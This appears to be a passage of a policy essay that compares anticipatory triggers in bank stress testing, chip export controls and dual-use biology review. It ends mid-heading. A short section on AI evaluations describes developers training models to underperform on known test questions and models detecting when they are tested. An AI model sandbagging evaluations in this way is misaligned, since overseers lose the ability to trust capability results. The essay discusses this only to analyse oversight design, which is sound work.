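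In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the existing buffers in force until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. The 2026 test therefore had no effect on the buffers. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the frozen levels "outdated". The test's lack of effect gives some support to his warning about delay, although the first round of comments may be slower than later ones.

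The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on September 30, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count, which should make it harder to arrange a portfolio around a single shock.

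From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average a bank's two latest results. If the invented bank's projected fall shrank from 2.8 points to 1.8, its buffer would drop from 3.3 percent to the 2.5 percent floor under the old method, but only to 2.8 percent with averaging. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total. The drawback is that if a bank's risks suddenly grow, its buffer will reflect only half the effect in the first year.

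### Raising capital during a credit boom

International regulators built another anticipatory trigger after the crisis. The countercyclical buffer, part of the 2010 Basel III agreement on bank rules, is extra capital that national authorities can require when lending grows unusually fast. The guide for setting it starts from the ratio of private credit to GDP and subtracts that ratio's long-run trend. The result is the credit gap. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points,

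buffer guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

Under the Basel guide, the countercyclical capital buffer is zero when the credit-to-GDP gap is below 2 percentage points and rises linearly to a maximum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. Authorities normally give banks up to a year to meet an increase, but can remove the buffer immediately when a crisis begins.

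Research at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that wrote the guide, found that the gap had been one of the best single warning signs of past banking crises. But the ratio rises when GDP falls, even if nobody borrows more. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina pointed out in 2011 that following the guide could therefore mean requiring more capital in a recession. The estimated trend also stays high for years after a large boom, so the gap may not show a new one.

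Basel III leaves the decision to national authorities for reasons like these. The Bank of England has required a buffer in years when the guide indicated zero. The Federal Reserve adopted its own policy in 2016 and kept the buffer at zero throughout the expansion that followed. This discretion lets officials correct for a poor indicator, but it also allows the forbearance that Congress tried to restrict in 1991.

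### Credit Suisse and the bonds that vanished

Some triggers are written into private contracts. A contingent convertible bond turns into shares, or loses its value, if the bank's capital ratio falls to a set level. The bank then owes less when it needs help, and its investors pay instead of the public. Many of these bonds also have a second trigger, which applies if the authorities find that the bank can't survive without support.

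Credit Suisse had issued such bonds with capital triggers of up to 7 percent. At the end of 2022 its capital ratio was 14.1 percent. On March 15, 2023, as customers withdrew their money, the Swiss authorities announced that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements, according to AWP's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). Four days later UBS agreed to take it over with state support. The Swiss regulator, Finma, relied on the second trigger to order Credit Suisse to write off about $17.3 billion of the bonds.

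Bondholders took the decision to court. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reports that in October 2025 a Swiss court annulled the write-off in a partial ruling on appeals by about 3,600 investors. The court held that the bank had been adequately capitalized and that the state's help concerned liquidity, so the contractual condition for a write-off had not been met. Finma and UBS appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the authorities contend that investors should have known the conditions in the fine print, while the bondholders argue that shareholders should have taken losses first. The capital trigger was clear but far too slow, and the meaning of the trigger that was fast enough was still in dispute more than three years later.

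### When the trigger changes the price

Share prices move faster than accounting ratios, but using them as triggers instead is a problem because investors price in what they expect the trigger to do.

Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analyzed this problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose a supervisor helps any bank whose shares trade below $8, and the help adds $3 to the value of each share. A weak bank's shares are worth $7 without help. If investors expect help, they will pay $10, but at $10 the supervisor sees no reason to act. If investors then expect no help, the price falls to $7 and the supervisor steps in. Neither price is consistent with the response it causes. A healthy bank's shares could also trade at $10, so the supervisor can't tell from that price whether a bank is weak or healthy. Bond and colleagues concluded that supervisors can learn from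 prices in such cases only if their own information is good enough.

Convertible bonds with a share-price trigger have a related problem, which Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang analyzed in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015). Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, $80 in ordinary debt, a $10 convertible bond and ten shares. Without conversion, each share is worth $1. The bond converts if the share price falls to 80 cents.

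- **Bondholders receive 20 shares.** Conversion would leave $20 of equity divided among 30 shares, or 67 cents each. Both $1 and 67 cents are now possible prices, because each makes itself true. Fear of conversion can cause it in a sound bank.
- **Bondholders receive 5 shares.** If the bank's assets fall to $97, its shares are worth 70 cents without conversion, which sets off the trigger. Conversion would raise them to $1.13, which is too high to set it off. No price fits.

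The problem disappears in this example if bondholders receive 12.5 shares, worth exactly $10 at the trigger price, because conversion at that price then moves no wealth between them and existing shareholders. This would be hard to guarantee over time in a real contract, which is one reason to keep using capital ratios despite their lag.

### The same problems in AI evaluations

A capability evaluation should give earlier warning than a capital ratio does, but its result can go out of date as the company improves the model. A fixed reporting schedule can miss such changes, much as quarterly capital reports do. The GAO's remedy was to monitor earlier signs as well, and Anthropic's first policy similarly tied new tests to growth in effective compute.

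Preparation for the test may be harder to deal with. A bank wants to look resilient, while an AI developer facing an expensive safeguard wants its model to look incapable. If the developer knows the questions, it could train the model to do badly on them while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place. Like a macro hedge, this would improve the result without reducing the risk. Models that can detect when they are being tested make the problem worse, even if the developer is honest.

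Barr's solution of cutting the link between the test and the requirement won't work for an if-then commitment, because the commitment consists of that link. Keeping the test secret is also harder, because AI companies often write and run the tests that decide what they must do, whereas the Federal Reserve runs its own models. An outside evaluator could keep the questions confidential and change them regularly, while the company published the threshold and the rules for interpreting the results. Outsiders could then compare companies' standards, and no developer would see the test in advance.

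## Export controls: performance parameters for computers and chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, publishes the exact formula and threshold that determine whether a product needs an export license. Chip makers can therefore check their own products, whereas banks long had to guess at parts of the Federal Reserve's models. The formula turns a machine's specification into a single number, the control parameter. If that number reaches the threshold, the exporter needs a license to ship the machine to certain countries.

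The exporter normally classifies its own product, using the data sheet to determine whether it meets the control's performance threshold. Officials then decide whether the sale may go ahead. They start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption, which they call case-by-case review. They can therefore change a control's effect by changing the presumption and leaving the threshold as it is, as they did for China in 2026.

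### From MTOPS to total processing performance

For more than a decade before 2006, the parameter for computers was composite theoretical performance (CTP), which counts millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For each processor,

theoretical performance (*TP*) = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96).

*R* is the number of operations per second, in millions, and *WL* is the length in bits of the numbers the processor works on. Operations on 64-bit numbers count in full, and those on 32-bit numbers count for two-thirds. For processors that share a memory,

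CTP = *TP*₁ + 0.75 × (*TP*₂ + … + *TP*ₙ).

Four 64-bit processors that share a memory and each perform 500 million operations a second have a combined rating of 500 + 0.75 × 1,500 = 1,625 MTOPS, because the first processor counts in full and the other three are weighted at 0.75. Processors joined by slower links get lower weights.

This formula became less accurate as makers of ordinary processors added fast operations on short numbers to handle multimedia. Counting these operations overstated the machines' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were more useful for national-security work.

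BIS therefore switched to adjusted peak performance (APP), which it had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Officials based these weights on an analysis of applications and benchmark results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the threshold was 0.75 WT. A machine with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one with non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion.

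APP is a poor measure for AI, because neural networks do most of their arithmetic on the short numbers that it leaves out. BIS introduced a separate parameter for AI chips in 2022 and revised it the next year as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *B*

*M* is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and *B* is the bit length. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

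Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the same figure. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at either bit length. This is 3.3 times the main license threshold of 4,800.

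### Where to put the line

In the 1990s the US government periodically asked researchers whether its computer controls still made sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) supplied a framework for answering, and Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) applied it again. Controls can work only if three premises hold:

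- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and people without them can solve only much cruder versions, if any.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The first premise sets an upper limit on the control threshold, and the third sets a lower limit. If a weapons calculation needs 10,000 MTOPS and anyone can easily get a 7,000-MTOPS machine, a threshold between the two could keep the calculation out of reach. Once freely available machines reach 10,000 MTOPS, no threshold can do so.

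These figures are close to the real ones. According to GAO's summary, the 1995 study placed important applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. It concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. The study was much of the basis for the changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995. By 1998, the researchers found that the controls were still viable but much weaker, because few applications now strongly satisfied all three premises.

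Koessler and colleagues' method for setting AI capability thresholds is similar, but the computer studies had the advantage that a simulation of a given size needs a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic. Nobody can calculate how many operations it takes to produce a model that gives good advice on weapons.

### Ordinary computers overtake the line

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them instead. The government kept fixed thresholds and raised them manually. In September 1993, it raised the threshold that defined a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. After that, the licensing thresholds for countries such as China, Russia and India rose as follows.

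| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years. In 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, and Apple ran an advertisement about it that showed the computer surrounded by tanks.

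Buyers could also connect several ordinary computers. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. When BIS set the 0.75 WT line in 2006, it took account of such clusters in China that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest machines. The Wassenaar members later raised that line too.

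These revisions were hard to keep track of. BIS admitted in 2006 that one provision still used a level of 500 MTOPS because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main level.

Each increase made sense under the third premise, since requiring a license for something that any electronics shop sells is pointless. But the threshold came to reflect what was widely available rather than what was dangerous. A calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed no more than that in 2002, when a foreign military could buy a machine 19 times as powerful without a license.

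### Chips designed to fall under the line

Large AI models were a new application that needed the best hardware, and in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for a chip if its processing score, which BIS calculated much like TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

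Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power and a link speed of 400. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower link and a processing score still more than three times the control threshold. Both chips were legal. The chips that train a large model must exchange data constantly, so the slower link was a handicap, but not a large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

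The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed condition, which was enough to bring in the A800 and H800. It also dealt with another possible workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips, by adding a second parameter:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimeters

A data-center chip now falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100's area is 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density, so each would still need a license. Nvidia would have to divide it into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, to get below the lower limit of 1,600. Its customers would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would waste much of the chips' power.

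A lower tier, with lighter requirements for some exports, begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below both thresholds. It was much slower than the H100 at training but had faster memory, which helps in running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 anyway, but agreed that summer to let sales resume.

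The delay in fixing the rule mattered as much as the loophole. BIS had refused to give industry six months' notice of the 2022 controls because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. Those buyers could still buy the A800 and H800 for about a year, until the new rule took effect in November 2023.

### A control on model weights

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration extended the controls from chips to trained models. BIS began requiring a license for the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Like some AI safety laws, the rule used a compute threshold, which it set at 10²⁶ training operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate would take about 290 days to reach it.

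The rule exempted models with published weights and closed models no more powerful than the best of those. The effective threshold would therefore have risen automatically as published models improved. The National Academies appendix had suggested roughly this kind of indexing for computers.

Most of the public argument was about another part of the rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips many of them could buy. Two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The official reasons, according to AFP's *US Reverses Biden-era Export Controls On Advanced AI Chips*, were that the rule would hurt American innovation and damage relations with countries it "downgraded to second-tier status".

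These objections concerned the chip quotas and had little to do with whether training compute is a good sign of danger. The control on model weights was abandoned along with the rest of the rule before any company had to comply with it. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, so for 18 months the rule formally remained in place while the agency openly promised not to enforce it.

### The chip rules at the end of 2026

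The older chip controls stayed in force. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 license requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The rules for buyers in China, however, became looser in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time officials had fitted the threshold to an existing chip, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the MI325X and Nvidia's H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according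 to the law firm Pillsbury. Exporters still needed a license at a TPP of 4,800, but they might now get one for a chip with more than four times that score. The H20, which Nvidia had kept under 2,400, had less than a sixth of the H200's TPP.

Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. The laboratory checks that the chips match the specification in the license application, but it doesn't test anything the buyer has built with earlier chips.

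Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. A commenter warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it was concerned too. Writing a rule for it took three more years. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

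The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). About 758 H100s exceed that figure. Capacity at linked data centers counts together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one cluster over several buildings. If a data center won't give enough information about its customers, BIS will presume the exporter knew. The control can also apply to chips already in place if the data center later starts serving such customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Separately, most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a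 license, regardless of who rents them.

The 12-million threshold is low for a rule about training the best models. At 40 percent of their peak rate, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, but it also covers a lot of ordinary business. BIS exempted computing that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, provided that a report is filed. This exemption is one of the few provisions that depend on how the chips are used.

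Even when a control sets an exact number, people can dispute what it applies to. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS now maintains that the 2023 controls always applied to chips for a data center where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight note that BIS has told companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

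### What the parameter measures

TPP measures a chip's peak performance under ideal conditions. It doesn't measure how many chips a buyer has, how well the buyer's software uses them or what the buyer wants them for. Two laboratories with identical chips can train models of very different ability, and better algorithms let a laboratory get the same result from fewer operations. Officials can therefore infer only a potential use from TPP, and they do so without testing what any user can do.

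An exporter can calculate a chip's performance parameter before anyone has trained a model, and without the buyer's help. The parameter is also harder to fake than the result of a capability evaluation, because a company that slows a chip down to meet the threshold has actually reduced its performance. Designing chips to stay under the threshold still causes problems when the formula leaves out a useful feature, as it did with the H20's memory.

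Export controls are anticipatory triggers. BIS restricted chips without waiting for a weapon designed with AI, just as its predecessors restricted supercomputers without waiting for a particular bomb. They could act early partly because the restrictions targeted rivals, who had no say in the decision. The January 2025 rule also restricted exports to friendly countries, including Mexico and Portugal. Those countries complained, Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the rule, and the government abandoned it within four months.

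## Dual-use biology: categories of experiment that require review

Reviewers of hazardous biology have to forecast how a proposed experiment will change a virus, whereas an exporter can calculate a chip's performance from its data sheet. For most of the period since 2012, a US project needed review if it used a listed pathogen or toxin and could reasonably be anticipated to produce a listed effect, such as greater transmissibility. Of the triggers in older fields, this is the closest to an AI capability threshold.

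The effects come largely from a 2004 report by the National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
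- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee had a real case to work from. In 2001, Australian researchers seeking a way to make mice infertile reported adding an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The modified virus killed even many vaccinated mice. This result was unintended, but someone could have tried the same change on smallpox. The anthrax letters of 2001 made the subject more urgent, although they did not involve an engineered pathogen.

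The Fink committee wanted scientists to do most of the oversight themselves, through the local committees that already reviewed genetic engineering. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed defining "dual use research of concern" as research that can be reasonably anticipated to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The government adopted a version of this definition in 2012.

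### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu was deadly but rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Fouchier's team introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, so that the versions that grew best took over. The resulting virus spread through the air to ferrets in neighboring cages. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and this hybrid also spread between ferrets.

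The NSABB saw the results only after both teams had made the viruses and submitted their papers to journals, so the whole debate was about publication. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the work. The following March, after the teams had revised the papers, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12–6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export license for his manuscript. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012.

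*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the later American rules to these papers. The earliest of those rules, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), appeared the same week as the board's March vote. It moved the decision to the point at which an agency considers a grant or reviews its progress. If it had existed when the two teams applied for money, NIH would have worked through these steps:

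1. **Agent.** The policy lists 15 agents, including highly pathogenic avian influenza. Fouchier's virus fits. Kawaoka's is less clear, because only one of its eight gene segments came from H5N1 and the policy doesn't say how to treat hybrids.
2. **Effect.** The policy covers research that produces, aims to produce or can reasonably be anticipated to produce one of seven effects. The ferret studies aimed at two of them, greater transmissibility and a change of host range.
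3. **Determination.** NIH, as the funding agency, decides whether someone could directly misuse the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. A recipe for transmissible bird flu almost certainly qualifies.
4. **Response.** NIH weighs risks and benefits and agrees on a plan to reduce the risks, for instance by changing the experiment, adding precautions or deciding how to publish. If that isn't enough, it can ask the researchers to withhold details, classify the work or refuse to fund it.

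NIH could have gone through all four steps and still funded the same experiments. The policy ensured that someone would decide beforehand, but it set no level of risk at which NIH had to refuse funding.

### Four policies and a pause

Later policies changed both the scope of the trigger and the people who decide.

| Policy | Scope | Who makes the determination | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents, seven effects | Funding agency | Plan to reduce risks; as a last resort, classification or no funding |
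| 2014 | The same agents and effects | Institution's review committee, in consultation with the funding agency | Institution drafts the plan and the agency approves it |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with no list | Funding agency refers projects to a department-level panel | Agency decides whether to fund, and on what terms |
| 2024, Category 1 | A much longer list, nine effects | Institution's committee; funding agency verifies | Experiments wait until the agency approves the plan |
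| 2024, Category 2 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with no list | As for Category 1, plus a department-level panel that advises the agency | Experiments wait until the agency also finds that the benefits justify the risks |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, seven effects | Investigator and institution certify; agency checks, with advice from one government-wide body | No federal money for "dangerous" work; review for "potentially" dangerous work |

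The 2014 policy took effect a year after its release. Investigators who used any of the 15 agents had to tell a committee at their institution, which decided whether the project was of concern. The policy also covered privately funded work with those agents at institutions that received federal money for life sciences.

Accidents had meanwhile drawn attention to the laboratories themselves. In 2014 CDC staff mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the Senate that these incidents led the White House to order a review of the whole system. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, if they could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Francis Collins, NIH's director, later said the pause had halted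 21 projects, ten of which received exceptions.

The pause lasted three years. NSABB (2016) records that a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, analysed the risks and benefits in detail, and that the pause would end once the government had a new policy. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, adopted one in December 2017. The new policy dropped the list of agents and covered research that could be reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was one that researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A virus that spread widely but killed a small share of those it infected might not have been virulent enough to qualify.

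The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) relaxed that condition to moderate or severe disease. It also combined the earlier policies into one system. Category 1 extended the old list to dozens more agents, including most of those that usually require high-containment laboratories. Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a "major step forward" and said it took more than two years of discussion. Institutions had a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025.

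### What "reasonably anticipated" means

In 2023 the GAO criticized the 2017 framework because it gave officials no standard for deciding what counted as "reasonably anticipated". The 2024 policy defines the term as an outcome that people with relevant expertise would generally expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome that is highly unlikely doesn't count.

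The definition contains no number, so two panels could still disagree about whether a 3 percent chance meets it. A low threshold makes sense partly because small chances add up across a field. If 20 independent projects each have a 5 percent chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

An AI developer can train a model and then test it before release, but a virologist can't safely do the equivalent, because testing whether a modified virus spreads requires making it. Review therefore has to come before the experiment and depend on expert judgment, which leaves a good deal of uncertainty. For example, CDC researchers reported in 2006 that hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus failed to spread between ferrets, and some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals.

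That doubt matters when the 2024 policy is applied to the ferret studies. Natural H5N1 probably didn't meet the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, since it spread poorly among people. But Category 2 also covers a pathogen if the planned changes can reasonably be anticipated to give it that potential. Greater transmissibility in humans is one of the listed effects, and spread between ferrets is evidence for it. The studies would most likely have gone to a department-level panel and could not have started until NIH found that the benefits justified the risks.

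Under the 2024 definitions, a skeptical investigator could have argued that the project was out of scope because it was highly unlikely to succeed. The 2012 policy would have covered the project anyway, because it included research that "aims to produce" a listed effect, but the 2024 definitions dropped those words. They did cover research that unexpectedly produced such an effect, and the investigator then had to stop and report it, but by then the virus would exist. Arguing that success was unlikely would have been awkward in a grant application, which has to persuade the same agency that the experiment is worth funding.

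### From review to prohibition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH carried out the order in June through its *Implementation Update* (2025). According to the text quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was in place.

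Officials then disagreed over who should decide which projects were dangerous. According to an NIH statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then used their own expertise to remove those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, directed them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, because the leadership thought the order had reserved that judgment for a later stage.

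The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, returned to seven effects very close to those of 2012 but applied them to any biological agent. Research is "dangerous" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it. The ferret experiments sought greater transmissibility, so they would now be ineligible for federal funding. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such work, reaches the same conclusion in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026).

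Research that only has the potential to produce one of the effects can still receive funding after review by a single government-wide body. The policy defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, worded almost exactly as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define "substantial risk". The same test therefore still triggers review, but a second, vaguer test now separates research that needs review from research that is banned. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions to develop a defensible way of telling the two apart.

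The purpose of the review has changed too. In 2024 a panel could conclude that a dangerous experiment was worth doing with better precautions. Under the 2026 policy, the risk-reduction plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. A footnote still requires reviewers to weigh the benefits of work on medical countermeasures, with no explanation of how this fits with the ban.

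The review body was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17, and another gives them 180 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept potentially dangerous work on hold until NIH set its own requirements. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reported in August that projects flagged in June 2025 were still suspended. A November 17 summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentioned no agency guidance, so some of these projects may well have stayed on hold for the rest of the year.

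All of these policies work mainly as conditions of federal funding. According to the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous research by every American organization would require new legislation. The separate select agent regulations have the force of law, but they mostly control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins.

### How well the reviews have worked

By early 2023, five years after the 2017 framework took effect, the department had reviewed only three projects under it. Two continued the Fouchier and Kawaoka flu research. The department approved those two in 2018 without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from the journal *Science* the next year. Three reviews could be appropriate if very few people do such work or if the prospect of review deters them, but the funding agency could also have referred too few projects. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they didn't know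 which projects the agency had considered but not referred.

One earlier case gives some reason for concern. During the funding pause, an NIH committee let EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, continue combining parts of bat coronaviruses. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* portrays the vetting as informal and says that members relied on assumptions they could have checked. The publisher is a campaign group critical of the research, but it bases the account on the committee's emails.

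NIH added its own trigger to the grant, which required the researchers to stop and tell the agency if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with a hybrid became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it. A growth limit is much easier to check than a forecast, but NIH still depended on EcoHealth to report the result.

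#### Lists and unlisted agents

The 15 agents listed in 2012 did not include mousepox, the virus behind the most famous example in 2004, or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* found "substantial gaps" in the policies, and Wain-Hobson argues that no list can cover everything biologists might do. A list of dangerous agents also becomes less useful as harmless agents become easier to make dangerous.

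Even a policy without a list can lead to disputes over which baseline to use. In 2022, researchers at Boston University gave the original Covid-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80 percent of infected mice. Critics said the team had created a more dangerous virus, since Omicron had killed none. The university denied this because the original strain had killed every mouse infected with it.

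The case for lists is that anyone can apply them quickly. A scientist who works with baker's yeast can see in a minute that none of the 15 agents is involved. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-sciences money to evaluate every life-sciences project, whatever organism it uses. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

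Worked examples can narrow a broad definition without bringing back a list. According to Texas Tech University's guide to the 2024 policy, Category 2 normally excludes work on antiviral drugs for human viruses already in circulation, unless drug-resistant strains could reasonably be anticipated to have enhanced pandemic potential. Category 2 also excludes studies of which animals a virus can infect, provided they involve no serial transmission. That exclusion would not cover passing a virus repeatedly from ferret to ferret, as Fouchier's team did.

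#### Researchers who judge their own work

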